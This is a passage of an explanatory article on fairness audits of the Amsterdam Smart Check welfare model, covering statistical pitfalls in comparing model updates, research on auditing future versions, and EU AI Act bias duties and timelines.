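The invented model does this because it predicts better. With Smart Check, the trade-off did occur. Reweighting changed which people it flagged, narrowing the gap in false-positive rates but widening the gap in false discovery rates. Developers should expect such trade-offs but shouldn't assume they are unavoidable, since better features or more reliable labels might narrow several gaps at once.

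The invented model also shows how Amsterdam's chosen measure can miss a disparity. The model wrongly flags 8% of all applicants in each group, so the city would have judged the groups equally treated. Yet a blameless non-Dutch applicant is about a third more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group is blameless.

The base rates came from subjective labels. If one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants whom Smart Check seemed to flag correctly had been wrongly labelled by staff as worth investigating, the true false discovery rate for that group would have been 40.0%, and the apparent disadvantage of Dutch applicants on this measure would have disappeared. The theorem applies to whatever labels an auditor uses, so part of the conflict it describes between measures may come from the labels.

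### Comparing the old model with the new one

An organisation that updates a model can test the old and new versions on the same cases, using only cases that neither version was trained on and that nobody used to choose between them. Because the cases are the same, changes in the applicants can't explain any difference in results. The auditor also needs reliable outcome data for people whom neither version flagged, so some of the cases have to come from a random sample.

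Suppose an auditor tests an old model and its updated version on the records of 1,000 women who did nothing wrong. Both models flag 180 of them, only the old model flags 70, only the new one flags 20, and neither flags the other 730. The false-positive rate for women has fallen from 25% to 20%, although the update harmed the 20 women whom only the new model flags. The margin of error on this five-point improvement is about 1.8 points. If the auditor had tested each model on a different 1,000 women, it would have been about 3.7 points.

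Testing both models on the same cases doesn't always make the comparison more precise when an auditor is comparing the gap between two groups. Ceross and Zhu simulated pairs of models whose predictions were correlated, as those of an old and a new version usually are. The correlation cut the variance of the comparison by about half when both models' gaps ran in the same direction, but raised it by about half when the gaps ran in opposite directions, as they did in Amsterdam.

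#### Small samples exaggerate small gaps

Auditors often report only the size of a gap and not its direction, which can make groups with equal rates appear unequal on average. If men and women really have the same rate, one sample may still show a gap of 3 points against women and another a gap of 3 points against men. These gaps average to zero when the auditor records their direction, but to 3 points when the auditor records only their size.

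Ceross and Zhu calculated the effect for 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other. An old model with no gap would appear, on average, to have a 2-point gap. If the update really created a 5-point gap, the audit would therefore show an average increase of only about 3 points. Repeating the audit in ten periods and averaging the results makes the estimate less variable but doesn't correct this error.

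#### Choosing a method after seeing the data

An audit's conclusion can also depend on how the auditor calculates the margin for chance. In a common method, the bootstrap, the auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit cases, with repetition allowed, calculates the change in the gap, and repeats this 10,000 times. The percentile interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The basic interval is that range reflected around the original estimate.

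Suppose the gap fell by an estimated 1.5 points, and the percentile interval for the change runs from −2.3 to +0.1. The basic interval has the same width but runs from −3.1 to −0.7. If the auditor ignores changes of less than half a point, the percentile interval is inconclusive, but the basic interval shows a reduction.

Ceross and Zhu compared these methods in 2,000 simulated audits, where they could work out the true change. Each audit examined the gap in true-positive rates over ten periods of 1,250 cases each.

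| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Wrong verdicts as a share of all verdicts | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |

On the same data, the basic interval produced almost five times as many correct verdicts and more than fourteen times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts were false findings that the gap had shrunk. Even with 12,500 cases, most audits could not show whether the update had changed the gap by more than half a point.

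The basic interval did better in the earlier example, where the old model had no gap. It contained the true change in 69% of simulated audits, compared with 12% for the percentile interval. An auditor should therefore choose a method that suits the comparison before seeing the results. Otherwise an organisation that wants to announce an improvement can try methods until one shows it.

#### What happened to each group

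A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, as the frozen pneumonia model showed. Ceross and Zhu found another case with models that predicted Black and White people's employment from American census data. Regular updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates by 0.7 points on average, but the rate for Black people was 0.6 points higher than under the old model.

Ceross and Zhu got a different result from the same predictions when they weighted each record by the number of people it represented. By that measure, the gap had widened by 0.5 points. An audit report therefore has to specify which population its figures describe. Ceross and Zhu also ask for each group's error rates under both models, the sampling method, the source of the labels, how the auditor calculated the margin for chance, and the smallest change the auditor had decided in advance to treat as important.

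These comparisons use only the models' outputs on past cases, so they can't rule out concealment inside a model or a later feedback loop.

### Can one audit cover future updates?

A thorough audit can take months, and by then the owner may want to replace the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies whether an auditor could approve some future versions in advance. The auditor sees the current model's decisions on a sample of people but not how the model works. The owner also tells the auditor which family of models it might switch to, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

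The auditor then looks for models in that family with the same gap in selection rates as the current one. What Ajarra and Basu call weak auditing requires finding only one such model, while strong auditing requires finding all of them. With the full list, the owner could switch to any model on it without changing the gap.

The number of cases the auditor needs depends on how many ways the family can treat the two groups differently. A family that can accept or reject two women and one man in all eight possible combinations produces only five different gaps in selection rates, because some combinations give the same gap. Rejecting everyone and accepting everyone both give a gap of zero. Ajarra and Basu turn this kind of count into a measure of complexity called the SP dimension, where SP stands for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity.

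Weak auditing is provably possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite. The number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to the dimension and to 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how many examples a developer needs to learn a good model from the same family. Checking a model's selection rates can therefore require less information than reconstructing the model.

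In small experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 cases, their estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data about defendants and 0.8 points on student data. Both errors are larger than the half-point tolerance that Ajarra and Basu say the method met.

The guarantee is also limited to selection rates. These can stay the same while a model flags entirely different people, and the method does not check whether the flags are right. Ajarra and Basu also define the gap by its size alone. If a model flags 50% of non-Dutch and 35% of Dutch applicants, an update that swaps these rates would count as preserving the 15-point gap. An auditor in Amsterdam who used this definition could have approved a reversal of the bias.

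### What European law requires

Smart Check would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act because it is a tool for deciding on benefits. Three of the Act's articles cover how the developer of such a system (the "provider" in the Act) must deal with bias.

Article 10, which covers data, requires providers to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. To measure a gap between ethnic groups, a provider needs data on people's ethnicity, and data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow providers to use this sensitive data to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected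 the bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems built by others may do the same under similar conditions, but this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This describes the feedback loops in predictive policing and the Dutch childcare-benefits system. The wording clearly fits a model that adjusts itself, but whether it covers one that staff retrain once a year on records shaped by its decisions is less clear.

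Under Article 72, providers must monitor their systems after release and include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. This monitoring is meant to let providers learn from a system's use and correct problems in time, according to *Recital 155* as reproduced by the European Commission. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan.

#### When the duties apply

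The consolidated text in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* places Articles 10 and 15 in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, so they are postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

It is less clear when Article 72 takes effect. The postponement does not mention its chapter, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert lists monitoring as a duty from that day for some AI in regulated products. But Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part, and the Commission's timeline gives December 2027 for the Annex III rules, with no separate date for monitoring. It therefore seems more likely that a welfare or hiring model needs no monitoring plan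 until then, though the regulation doesn't say so directly.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This could discourage a private lender from correcting an old model, because a major redesign to reduce bias could bring an exempt model under all the new rules.

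#### The draft standard on bias

The Act doesn't specify which of the conflicting fairness measures in the Amsterdam figures to use. A European technical standard, prEN 18283, will give providers more detailed instructions on bias, but it is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, dates the English version November 2026.

In *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, Napolitano (2026) describes the draft that opened for public comment in October. The draft acknowledges that a provider can't optimise every fairness measure at once. Providers have to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set their error tolerance before testing. They record all this in a "bias profile" for the authorities. Napolitano objects that applicants have no right to see the profile in advance,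 and that most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

The final version of prEN 18283 may come quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, decided that AI standards can skip the usual formal vote if the response to the public consultation is positive. They would then leave the comments for the next version. If this happens with prEN 18283, providers may have to work with known faults in it for some time.

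Amsterdam had already taken many of the steps set out in the draft. It chose a measure, explained why, tested the first model and corrected the disparity it found. The bias against women and Dutch nationals appeared only when the city used the corrected model on new applicants. According to Napolitano, the draft requires tests of a system's data and outputs but only recommends testing its effects in the real world.
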